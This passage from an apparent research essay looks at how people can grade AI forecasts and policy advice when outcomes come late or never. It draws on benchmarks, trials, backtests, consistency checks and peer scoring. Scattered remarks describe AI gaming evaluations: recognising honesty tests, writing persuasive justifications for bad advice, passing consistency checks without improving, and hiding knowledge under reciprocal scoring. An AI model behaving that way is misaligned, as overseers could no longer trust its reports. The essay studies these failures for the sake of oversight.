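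Another objection was that experiments depend on the kind of judgement they are supposed to replace. The commenter had found two figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. The shorter figure seemed to measure how quickly the chemical left the gap between nerve cells, which isn't the same as reabsorption, so repeating the experiments would probably confirm both. Someone had to notice the difference before more data could help. Carlsmith answered that scientists could test this explanation once someone had suggested it. An honesty test could have the same kind of fault if it gives repeatable scores but measures whether a model can tell that it is being tested.

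A third commenter doubted that evaluation is usually a problem, because people notice bad work when it fails. A company with a poor head of marketing, for example, will eventually notice that it has no new customers. The commenter made an exception for work like bridge building and alignment research, where failure is distant and catastrophic. A national energy plan probably falls somewhere between marketing and bridge building.

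### Is the problem delay or vague criteria?

The main experiments differed in how clearly they defined success as well as in how fast feedback was, so feedback speed alone may not explain why AI did well where feedback was fast and badly where it was slow.

| Experiment | What counted as success | How soon anyone could know | How AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Better scores on public tests | Within hours | Beat researchers' untested ideas |
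| Sherburn | Matching an expert's result with less computing | Within five days | Beat the best expert attempts |
| Baig and colleagues | Agreement with researchers' preferences | Perhaps months, if someone ran the projects | Close to guessing |
| Zhong and colleagues | Similarity to papers published later | About a year | Well behind human researchers |

The table can't show whether delays or definitions matter more, because both get worse together. But delay probably doesn't explain the disagreement in TASTE. Baig and colleagues modelled the proposals on projects from a four-month research fellowship, so researchers could have got results from many of them within a year. Those results still might not have shown which project was more valuable, because researchers can agree on what an experiment found and disagree about how much it matters.

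When success is well defined, waiting longer for results seems to slow research without making it impossible to grade. Chen and colleagues expect this for failures that appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour to train. If each test took a week, the agents would try far fewer, but researchers could still tell which had worked, unless they had to make a decision before the results came in.

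Forecasting research adds a case missing here, a precise question whose answer takes decades. Tetlock's proliferation experts did fairly well on 25-year forecasts, so a long delay doesn't always make judgement useless. TASTE suggests that judgement can be close to useless even with a much shorter delay if nobody agrees on what counts as good.

The results fit the slow-feedback view better than the capability-lead view. AI outperformed experienced people on the measurable tasks, but they could still grade its work. AI had no demonstrated lead in choosing between proposals, yet reviewers mostly couldn't agree on which AI-written proposals were better. Overseers had more trouble with the judgement-based work, as the slow-feedback view predicts, though vague criteria seem to have caused more of that trouble than delay did.

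A better experiment would keep the criteria the same and vary only how long the results take. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI on finished research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. Researchers could ask people and AI systems which of two such projects had met a target set in advance, then compare their accuracy on projects that took a month and projects that took five years.

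The ministry could likewise make its criteria less vague by writing down what the energy plan has to achieve, such as keeping the price of electricity and the hours without power within set limits. Officials would then agree on how to score the plan in 2046, but they would still have to choose a plan now.

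## Can strategy and policy advice be graded when the alternative is never observed?

Suppose the energy ministry follows an AI's advice to build eight reactors instead of four. In 2046 electricity costs £90 per megawatt-hour, which is within the limit that officials wrote into the plan. They still don't know whether the advice was good, because they can't observe what the price would have been with four reactors. The advice saved the country a lot of money if that price would have been £110, but wasted some if it would have been £80.

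Even quick results don't show what would have happened under another option, because a country can try only one. If a ministry releases gas from storage on Monday and the price has fallen by Friday, the release may have caused the fall, but so may a forecast of mild weather. Delay is therefore only part of the reason strategy is hard to grade.

### An accurate forecast that points the wrong way

An overseer might try to get round this with conditional forecasts, but the ministry needs a causal forecast. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. For example, one forecast could give the probability of high electricity prices in 2046 if the government builds the reactors, and another the probability if it doesn't. Once the government has decided, officials can wait and score one of the two in the usual way. A causal forecast estimates how prices would change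 if the decision changed and everything else stayed the same.

The two can disagree even when the conditional forecast is perfectly accurate. Imagine 100 similar countries choosing whether to build reactors, with these invented numbers:

| | Countries | Share that build | Chance of high prices if they build | Chance of high prices if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand surges | 50 | 80% | 60% | 80% |
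| Demand stays flat | 50 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Building reactors lowers the risk of high prices in both rows. High prices would occur in 35 countries if all of them built and in 50 if none did. But most of the countries that build are those where demand surges, and prices there are likely to be high anyway. As a result, 25 of the 50 countries that build end up with high prices (50 per cent), compared with 16 of the 50 that don't (32 per cent). An official who saw those two figures could easily conclude that reactors make high prices more likely.

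Scoring makes this worse. An adviser who answers 50 and 32 per cent can expect an average Brier score of 0.234, while one who gives the causal figures, 35 and 50 per cent, can expect 0.261. Officials who chose the adviser with the better (lower) score would therefore get the one whose figures favour the wrong option. Neither adviser has made a mistake. They answered different questions, and only the first adviser's question has an answer that anyone can observe.

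One possible remedy, which Alexander describes from conversations with forecasting researchers, is to add more conditions. In the example, comparing builders with non-builders at each level of demand and averaging the results gives the correct reduction of 15 points. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI. At least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters, and it can also fail if the forecaster includes a consequence of the decision. For example, if reactors lower prices by reducing the need for gas, comparing only countries that burn the same amount of gas would hide that benefit.

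Commercial forecasters already sell simpler versions. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a service that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition, making both forecasts together to keep them coherent. This is useful, but the misleading figures of 50 and 32 per cent are coherent too. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggests asking an AI for the causal answer, but accepts that there is no fully reliable way to grade it afterwards.

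### Grading a decision by its luck

Even when officials can work out what the alternative would have led to, they may misjudge the decision. Suppose that storing extra gas costs £1 billion a year and prevents £20 billion of damage in a severe winter, and that one winter in ten is severe. On average, storage prevents £2 billion of damage a year, twice what it costs. But the country doesn't need the extra gas in nine years out of ten, and in those years critics who judge the decision by how it turned out will call it a waste.

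Psychologists call the habit of judging a decision by its result outcome bias. Both sound and reckless decisions can turn out well or badly, so a single result is weak evidence of whether the decision was sensible given what people knew when they made it.

Outcome bias could also spoil an AI's training. If officials rated advice each spring according to whether the country had used the gas, an AI trained on their ratings would learn to advise against storage. Training it on the money saved or lost would be better, because the savings from one severe winter exceed the losses from nine ordinary ones. But there is a 35 per cent chance that ten winters in a row will be ordinary, so even a decade of accurate accounts could make storage look like a waste.

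### Replaying a game with one choice changed

AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions, but there is much less evidence about conditional ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed not to fully understand them. Alexander gives no scores, and those models are now old. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions but expected gradual improvement. These experts were working on a new benchmark, with results due in a few months.

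In the meantime, the Institute has turned to Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, trade and fight. Players can save a game, change one thing and carry on from the same point, so researchers can see what would have happened after either choice. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, gave AI models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns, up to turn 270. They distinguish three kinds of forecast:

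- P(Y) is the probability of an outcome Y, such as a civilisation having more than a certain amount of gold at turn 150.
- P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in games where X happens, such as the civilisation becoming a republic. It may have become a republic because it was already doing well.
- P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when the researchers make X happen themselves by editing the saved game.

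The last of these is the causal forecast a ministry needs. In a pilot, the researchers either turned a civilisation into a republic or gave it 500 gold, then let the game continue. They told nine models about each change and asked for new forecasts. Every model's new forecasts were, on average, closer to the result than its old ones, with gains of 0.013 to 0.062.

A check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, was less encouraging. Adding a condition that changed nothing hardly moved its Brier score (0.165, against 0.169 without the condition). But when the researchers told it about the switch to a republic, it scored 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50 per cent every time. The model was therefore responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if". Lee and colleagues call these results a demonstration and not a full test. They also don't have a good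 human benchmark yet, because the ten people in their pilot did no better than spreading the probabilities evenly would have.

Replaying a game once with a different choice isn't enough to measure that choice's effect, since luck can also differ between the two versions. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same position many times with different random numbers. If researchers replayed each version 100 times, their estimate of how much the choice changed the chance of an event could be off by about 14 percentage points, or about 4 points with 1,000 replays of each. A ministry can't replay its decisions this way, so it sees only one outcome of the one policy it chose.

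A game like Freeciv can show whether an AI confuses conditional questions with causal ones, because researchers can find the right answer to both. Alexander thinks the difference in difficulty between the two may be similar in the real world, which would make the game a useful early guide. But Freeciv has fixed rules, and its computer players follow simple instructions. Gas exporters might respond to a country's new reactors by cutting their prices or signing contracts elsewhere, and an AI could do very well at Freeciv without knowing anything about that. Models that forecast real events well also tended to do well in the game, but the rank correlation was moderate, at 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

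### A trial with 640 businesses

Researchers can sometimes grade real advice by giving it to some people, chosen at random, and not others. If a trial includes enough businesses, those without the advice show how the advised businesses would have done on average without it, though not how any particular business would have done.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI business advice with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms and fast-food shops. Half could ask an adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4 any question over WhatsApp. The others got a standard business guide, which hardly anyone used. The researchers surveyed the owners about revenue and profit four times over the next two months and combined the answers into one index.

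On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference (0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16). But the effect differed with how well the business had been doing, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the AI lowered performance by nearly 10 per cent for owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, and may have raised it by over 15 per cent for those above the median.

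Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The typical owner got nearly two dozen suggestions, but the groups differed in which ones they followed. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that weaker performers more often cut prices and spent more on advertising, which raised costs without bringing in enough customers. Stronger performers chose ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and another entrepreneur found a source of power for use during blackouts.

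The weaker performers seem to have been unable to tell good advice from bad, even though GPT-4 was far from superhuman at running a business. This supports the slow-feedback view's claim that oversight can fail before AI is far ahead. But stronger and weaker performers waited equally long for results, so delay can't explain the difference between them. If the weaker performers also knew less about business, the AI had a larger lead over them, and the capability-lead view would predict their worse judgment. Their choices may also have had other causes. For example, an owner without savings can't buy a generator and can only cut prices. The analysis of which suggestions people followed was also exploratory.

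The trial ran in 2023 with GPT-4, now a very old model, so the results don't show how useful a 2026 model's advice would be. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a newer trial, registered in June 2026, of an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala. Even a perfect trial of this kind would grade only the decision to provide an adviser. To learn whether cutting prices was good advice, researchers would have to choose at random who received that suggestion.

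### Forecasting the results of policy experiments

Randomised trials also let us score causal forecasts, because each trial eventually produces an estimate of the policy's effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the published plans for economics experiments and asked them to predict the results. The main sample contained 1,459 effects from 36 papers, nearly all of which reported randomised trials. Every paper came out after the knowledge cutoff of the models tested on it, and the models couldn't search the internet.

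The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, predicted 862 effects from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082 standard deviations. If households' annual electricity use had a standard deviation of 2,000 kilowatt-hours, an error of 0.053 standard deviations would be about 106 kilowatt-hours.

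The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7 and 82.9 per cent of the time, and results with wider ranges were harder to predict. An official could use those ranges to decide which policies most need a trial.

Astra's errors are still large compared with the effects. Always predicting no effect gave a mean squared error of 0.040, which implies a typical effect of about 0.20 standard deviations. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, which implies a typical error of about 0.15. Some of that comes from noise in the trials, and after Vivalt removed it where possible, the typical error was about 0.12. Large errors on a few papers account for much of the total.

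Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, so the results don't show whether the models beat experts on the same trials. The sample also favours studies with detailed plans and results that are easy to match to a question. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans reached the main analysis. But the test grades an AI on what a decision causes, which scores on elections and gas prices can't do. An official could use such a record to choose an adviser on tutoring schemes or cash grants. It would be less useful for choosing one on reactors, because no trial has randomly assigned reactors to countries.

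### Estimating what would have happened

Where nobody runs a trial, researchers can try to estimate statistically what would have happened under the alternative. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) uses this method to test AI on Weibo Annotations, a fact-checking system in which users of the Chinese social network add notes to posts. For each of five changes in the platform's policy, the researchers used earlier data to estimate what activity would have been without the change, then compared the estimate with actual activity. They counted a difference of more than 20 per cent as an increase or a decrease. AI models and 12 people who knew the system then answered the same 40 questions about the effects.

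The accuracy of the grades depends on the estimate of what would have happened without the policy change. Suppose users write 1,300 notes a day after a change, and the statistical model estimates that they would otherwise have written 1,000. The rise is 30 per cent, so the right answer is "increase". If they would really have written 1,100, the rise is only 18 per cent and the right answer is "stable". Anything else that happened around the same time, such as a big news story, could cause an error of that size. The 40 questions also concern only five policy changes, so they are far from independent.

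For a national energy plan, the estimate would have to account for twenty years of new technology, wars and changes of government. Two competent economists could produce very different figures for what the price would have been with four reactors, and an official would have no way to find out which was right.

### How governments and executives check AI advice

People already use AI for this kind of work. HM Treasury (2026) told the UK Parliament in June that its ministers, special advisers and officials have access to HMT-GPT, an internal tool built on Claude and ChatGPT. The Home Office (2026) gave a similar answer about government departments in general. Access doesn't mean everyone relies on it. Tech.eu (2026) reports that Peter Kyle, a former technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice, but the government's AI minister doesn't use it for ministerial business.

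The Treasury's answer describes security checks on the tool, which protect government data but don't test whether the advice is good. The person using the tool often has to judge that. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), which followed a freedom of information request, reports that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. The lack of central records matters as much as the lack of central checks, because without knowing which papers relied on AI, nobody can later compare how the decisions based on them turned out.

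Officials also have to decide how to use AI before they see its advice. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes research by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, who tried four ways of analysing 63 United Nations texts with language models. They found no technical criterion for choosing between the methods. A ministry could therefore give ministers a different picture of the same documents depending on which method it used, with no technical test to show which method was right.

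The consultancy Capgemini (2026) surveyed 500 senior executives and found that more than half used AI to support or inform strategic decisions. Most used it for research, analysis and summaries, but expected it to challenge their strategic thinking within three years. The survey may overstate how much executives rely on AI. Zillman (2026) reports in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves* that US business leaders use AI less often than their workers do.

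Dataiku, which sells AI software, commissioned a poll of 900 chief executives about how they check AI's recommendations. Only 4 per cent said they never ask for a justification, and about a third said that AI recommends and people approve. In both cases, people judge the advice by inspecting it. A justification may expose an obvious mistake, but an AI trained on people's approval may have learned to write convincing justifications for poor advice. A company could learn more by recording every recommendation, including those it rejected, and choosing at random which ones to follow when the stakes are low.

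### Which parts of a strategy the ministry can grade

The energy ministry could do something similar for parts of its plan. It can grade advice better when it can repeat the decision, choose at random who is affected and see results soon.

| Part of the strategy | How to learn about the alternative | How well the ministry can grade the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Letters asking households to save power | Send them to households chosen at random | Well, within months |
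| Cheaper electricity at night | Introduce it first in towns chosen at random | Fairly well, though a national scheme may work differently |
| Extra gas storage | Compare many winters and estimate the damage without it | Poorly, even after ten years |
| Number of reactors | Rely on a disputed estimate of a history that never happened | Hardly at all |
| How much to pay to avoid power cuts | No experiment can settle it | Only against aims that people have agreed |

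A good trial can still mislead if expanding the scheme changes electricity prices. If 5,000 households start charging their cars at night, the wholesale price barely moves. If 20 million do, night-time power may no longer be cheap, and each household could save much less than in the trial. The ministry can therefore grade the advice to run the scheme in a few towns more confidently than the advice to extend it nationwide.

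The last row would be a problem even if officials could see every possible future. Suppose eight reactors would lead to a price of £90 and one hour without power a year, while four would lead to £80 and six hours. A family struggling to pay its bills might prefer four, and a patient on a home ventilator might prefer eight. An AI that recommends eight has decided how much an hour without power matters, and accurate forecasts can't show that it decided correctly.

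## What can stand in for an outcome that comes late or never?

The energy ministry can run a trial of its letters to households, but it can't run one to compare eight reactors with four. For decisions like the one about reactors, officials need something they can score now in place of the outcome. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, and a useful test of each is whether an adviser who is confident but wrong could still score well.

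### Asking about the past

In a backtest, an AI has to forecast events that have already happened, using only what people knew beforehand. For example, the ministry could ask an AI in 2026 to forecast the 2025 gas price from information available at the end of 2023, and score the forecast the same afternoon because the actual price is already known. But the AI may have seen that price, or may be able to work it out.

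*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens. Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. Suppose a backtest run in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the testers can already know the answer only if it is no. An AI that realises it is taking a backtest can get this right without forecasting. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published set had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10 per cent in another.

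Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask that in advance, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers could use such clues to get more than 80 per cent of the set's yes-or-no questions right.

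Search engines also leak later information into searches limited to older pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because the search engine ranks old pages using what people came to care about later. A model's stated knowledge cutoff is also only a rough guide to what it knows. OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, gave the correct date of a mid-November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents once the researchers told it that its cutoff was November. It might have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit.

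Testers can fix some of this by using only questions where every possible answer would be known by now, and by leaving a gap of a few months after the official cutoff. A harder problem is that a backtest can reward gambling. Suppose the ministry asks 20 questions about a past winter, and all the answers depended on whether it was severe, which had a 50 per cent chance beforehand. An honest adviser answers 50 per cent throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25. An adviser who bets on a severe winter and answers 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the winter was severe and 0.81 if it was mild, for a much worse average of 0.41. But if another adviser makes the opposite bet, one of the two gamblers will always get the best score, and the ministry would hire a confident adviser who had been lucky.

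Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning. They recommend running several backtests with different start dates, so that no single event can determine all the results.

### A frozen archive

To keep search from leaking the answers, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, limited the AI to a frozen archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. They chose a date for each question, and the AI could read only what people had posted before then. Because the archive doesn't change, later edits can't give away the answer, and other researchers can repeat the test with new models.

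The researchers used 216 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and nine fairly small open models, all older than the events they were forecasting. Each model forecast five times from memory and five times with access to the archive, and the researchers averaged the results. The archive improved the Brier scores of eight models. The largest relative improvement was about 23 per cent, from 0.234 to 0.179. The ninth model's score worsened from 0.256 to 0.318.

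Searching helped most with sports, awards and commodity prices, which people on Reddit discuss in detail. It did the most harm on entertainment, where nearly all the questions were about whether a song would top the Billboard chart. Models working from memory usually predicted that a song wouldn't, which is correct for most songs. Models that could search found fans' excitement before a release and treated it as evidence that the song would reach number one. An energy adviser could make the same mistake after reading enthusiastic coverage of a new reactor design.

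The way the researchers chose the questions probably makes searching look more useful than it is. An AI checked how strongly earlier posts supported the outcome that later occurred, and the researchers kept only the questions with strong evidence. The questions are therefore likely to leave out events that surprised everyone, which would expose an adviser who was confident and wrong. The forecasts were also short-range, with a median of 23 days between the cutoff and the market's close.

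A twenty-year backtest needs a model trained without any information from the past twenty years. Some researchers now train models from scratch on old text, and Ye and colleagues cite a 13-billion-parameter one called Talkie, whose training text ends around 1930. The ministry could ask a model like that about energy demand in 1950. But only four twenty-year periods fit between 1930 and 2026 without overlapping, and comparing two advisers can easily take 40 or more separate events. A good score would also be for Talkie, not for the model the ministry would use to write its plan.

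### Catching contradictions

Some forecasts must be wrong whatever happens. If an AI gives a 60 per cent chance that a reactor will open by 2035 and a 60 per cent chance that it won't, at least one of those figures is wrong. A gambler could exploit the error by selling the AI a bet on each outcome that pays £1 if it wins. At the AI's own odds, each bet sells for 60p, so the gambler collects £1.20 and pays out £1, making 20p whether or not the reactor opens.

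In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using contradictions like this to test AI systems that people can't grade directly. The person checking has to know the rules that should relate the answers to each other, but not the answers themselves. The researchers put groups of related forecasting questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and counted how often its answers badly broke each rule.

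| Rule | Example | Serious violations by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent | Women will, or won't, hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question must not change the answer | Two versions of a question about banana exports | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can move in only one direction | The men's 100-metre world record can't get slower | 16.0% |
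| Conditional probabilities must fit together (Bayes' rule) | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 58.8% |

GPT-4 is now an old model, but the method also worked on Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any person. Even a beginner can see that rotating the board makes no difference to who is winning in a position with no pawns and no castling. Yet in a few cases, rotating or mirroring a position changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69 per cent. Large errors were rare, with only 0.09 per cent of 200,000 positions producing a gap of more than half a point on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). People can therefore catch some of the mistakes of an AI that is far better than they are, although they may have to search hard for them.

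Consistency checks can help even where people disagree about the right answer. Judges may disagree about who should get bail, but a longer criminal record shouldn't improve anyone's chances. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 refused a suspect bail but granted it when Fluri and colleagues made the suspect's record worse.

### How much does consistency reveal about accuracy?

A contradiction shows that an AI is wrong somewhere, though an AI can be wrong about everything without contradicting itself. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how closely consistency and accuracy go together. They ran ten checks on a range of models and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on questions whose answers were known.

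The most informative check used conditional forecasts. If an AI puts the chance of a carbon tax passing at 50 per cent, and the chance that gas demand halves if it passes at 60 per cent, it should put the chance of both happening at 30 per cent. The correlation between how badly models broke this rule and their Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent models were, if anything, worse forecasters.

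Better models tend to do better at most things, which explains part of these correlations. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 on one set of questions and 0.38 on the other. The study covered only a few models from 2024, and its questions resolved within months.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a model more accurate by making it more consistent. They asked it several related questions and adjusted its answers until they fitted together. The model became more consistent on the rules they had used, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. They warn that an AI trained to pass such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better; for example, answering 50 per cent to every question passes three of the ten checks.

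Researchers also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions whose outcomes will be known by 2028, several years after the first models answered them. They can then test whether consistency predicts accuracy over a longer period.

### Adding up risk over a century

Forecasts of the same risk over different lengths of time are useful for this kind of check. If the chance of an event is *f* each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

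1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through one year safely, and raising it to the power *T* gives the chance of getting through all *T* years safely. A yearly risk of 1 per cent becomes 63.4 per cent over a century. Tetlock and colleagues say people often mistakenly add the yearly risks and get 100 per cent, or average them and get 1 per cent.

In 1997 forecasters estimated the chance of nuclear war over several periods. The table compares their average estimates with what the rule gives if the ten-year estimate is right and the risk stays constant.

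| Period | Proliferation experts | Rule, from their 10-year figure | Non-experts | Rule, from their 10-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' answers are roughly consistent, while the non-experts' answers are consistent only if the risk falls sharply over time. An official could ask the non-experts whether they believed that. If they didn't, at least one of their figures would be wrong, but the official couldn't tell which from this check alone. The comparison is rough because averages can break the rule even when each person's answers follow it.

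The proliferation experts' forecasts about which countries would go nuclear also came closest to the rule, and they were more accurate than the non-experts'. This is some evidence that people who reason carefully about risk also estimate it better. But an adviser who puts the yearly risk of nuclear war at 0.1 per cent can apply the rule perfectly and get 9.5 per cent for the century. Another who starts from 1 per cent can apply it just as consistently, even though at least one of their estimates must be badly wrong.

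### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Another approach is to score forecasters against each other's answers. In reciprocal scoring, organisers split people with good forecasting records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the median answer of the other group. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question and answer honestly should do the same. The method is a form of peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their answers compare with other people's.

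Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers could all give the same lazy one. Three people asked how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, for example, could all say zero and collect the prize. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that this is unlikely if the forecasters have strong records and know that at least one of them will do serious work, because the others then have to do serious work too to match that person's answer.

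A test of reciprocal scoring used ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases, all of which came due within a month. It randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The Brier group could win a prize for a good Brier score, the reciprocal group for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the lottery group by chance. On the main measure of error (lower is better), the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group on a second measure, which took account of how people expressed their uncertainty. Rewarding people for matching good judges therefore worked almost as well as rewarding them for being right.

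That result doesn't show whether the method works on questions without answers, so Karger and colleagues tried it on some in the summer of 2020. Two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year, and how the number would change under 13 policies or combinations of them. They were to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. The energy ministry needs causal forecasts like these and can't score them.

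The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. However, the forecasters underestimated deaths in both years. Their median estimate for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and nearly 317,000 had occurred by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring couldn't reveal these errors, because forecasters who share a mistake will predict each other's answers very well.

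The forecasters might still have ranked the policies correctly, even though they were wrong about the total. Later research found that banning large gatherings and expanding contact tracing did relatively little, as they had predicted. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The orders they judged were stricter than most of those that American states adopted, so this comparison doesn't settle whether they were right.

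### When the best forecaster knows something the others don't

Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. Suppose an AI works out something about electricity demand that no human judge would think of. If the judges expect demand to rise by 20 per cent and the AI has good reason to expect 50, it will get a better score by saying 20. The problem is smaller when someone else is likely to find the same information. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a forecaster finds an important article in an uncommon language. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10 per cent chance of finding it too, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so it makes sense to use the article.

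This will happen more often as AI's lead grows. Replacing the human judges with other AI systems might help, but two panels of copies of one model could agree almost perfectly and both be wrong.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, suggest a way for judges to contribute when none of them knows the answer. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the problem isn't the heart. Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the one in that field. If the specialist says no, they check whether the AI avoided that answer. From the share of questions on which it did, *q*, they can estimate how often the AI is right:

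accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, an AI that avoids the rejected answer 90 per cent of the time is right about 70 per cent of the time (3 × 0.9 − 2). The second figure is lower because an AI can avoid the rejected answer and still pick another wrong one. In this example, researchers would need 386 rejected answers to estimate the AI's accuracy as precisely as they could with 100 correct ones.

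The ministry could use specialists in a similar way to reject bad options. A grid engineer might not know how many reactors would be best but still know that the network can't carry power from eight by 2040. But the formula works only if each question has one right answer and the specialists are right about what they reject. If every engineer underestimates how quickly the grid can grow, an AI that makes the same mistake will get a good score.

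### Watching for early signs

The ministry may be able to get some evidence about demand in 2046 before then. It could score advisers on their forecasts of an earlier event that should move with that demand, such as annual heat pump sales passing a million by 2029.

Suppose officials think high and low demand in 2046 are equally likely. They estimate that heat pump sales have an 80 per cent chance of passing a million if the country is heading for high demand, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. If sales do pass a million, the chance of high demand rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If they don't, it falls to 22 per cent. Learning this in 2029 would be useful because the ministry could still change some of its orders.

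Now suppose the government makes a million heat pumps a target and pays households to buy them. Sales might then have a 95 per cent chance of passing a million whether the country is heading for high demand or not. Reaching the target would then leave the chance of high demand at 50 per cent, so the indicator would be worthless. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. An AI adviser could cause the same problem if its developer trained it to recommend plans that improve the early figures. It might learn to recommend subsidies that bring sales forward by a year or two without changing demand in 2046.

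The same can happen to the honesty tests that developers use when a more direct test would be unsafe. If they keep adjusting a model until it passes, a good score becomes weaker evidence that the model is honest.

An early sign can also mislead when nobody is trying to influence it. An adviser might forecast heat pump sales very well but be wrong about how much electricity the pumps will use in 2046. The ministry can score the sales forecast in 2029, but not the assumption that connects sales to demand. Old data can help if the same connection held in earlier decades. Good early signs are especially hard to find for risks that could destroy humanity, according to Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. One of their suggestions is to score forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' views, including which questions those forecasters think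 are most worth asking.

An adviser's short-range record on a subject can also be an early sign of long-range accuracy. In the 25-year study by Tetlock and colleagues, experts were slightly ahead on one subject after five years, and they were ahead on the same subject after 25. With only two subjects, this could be a coincidence. But it suggests that the ministry should score its advisers on five-year energy forecasts rather than on general news, even though it will probably have replaced any AI adviser before those forecasts come due.

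### Checking the reasoning one step at a time

If officials can't score the result, they can try to score the work that led to it. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). In process supervision, people approve or correct each step of an AI's reasoning and train the AI on those judgements, so they don't have to wait for the outcome. Similarly, engineers designing a bridge calculate the loads and check the calculations, because they can't build many bridges to see which ones fall down.

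The method depends on decomposition, or breaking a hard question into parts that people can judge. An AI might split electricity demand in 2046 into the number of households, the number of cars per household, the share of cars that are electric, the miles each one travels and the electricity it uses per mile. A different expert could then check each part.

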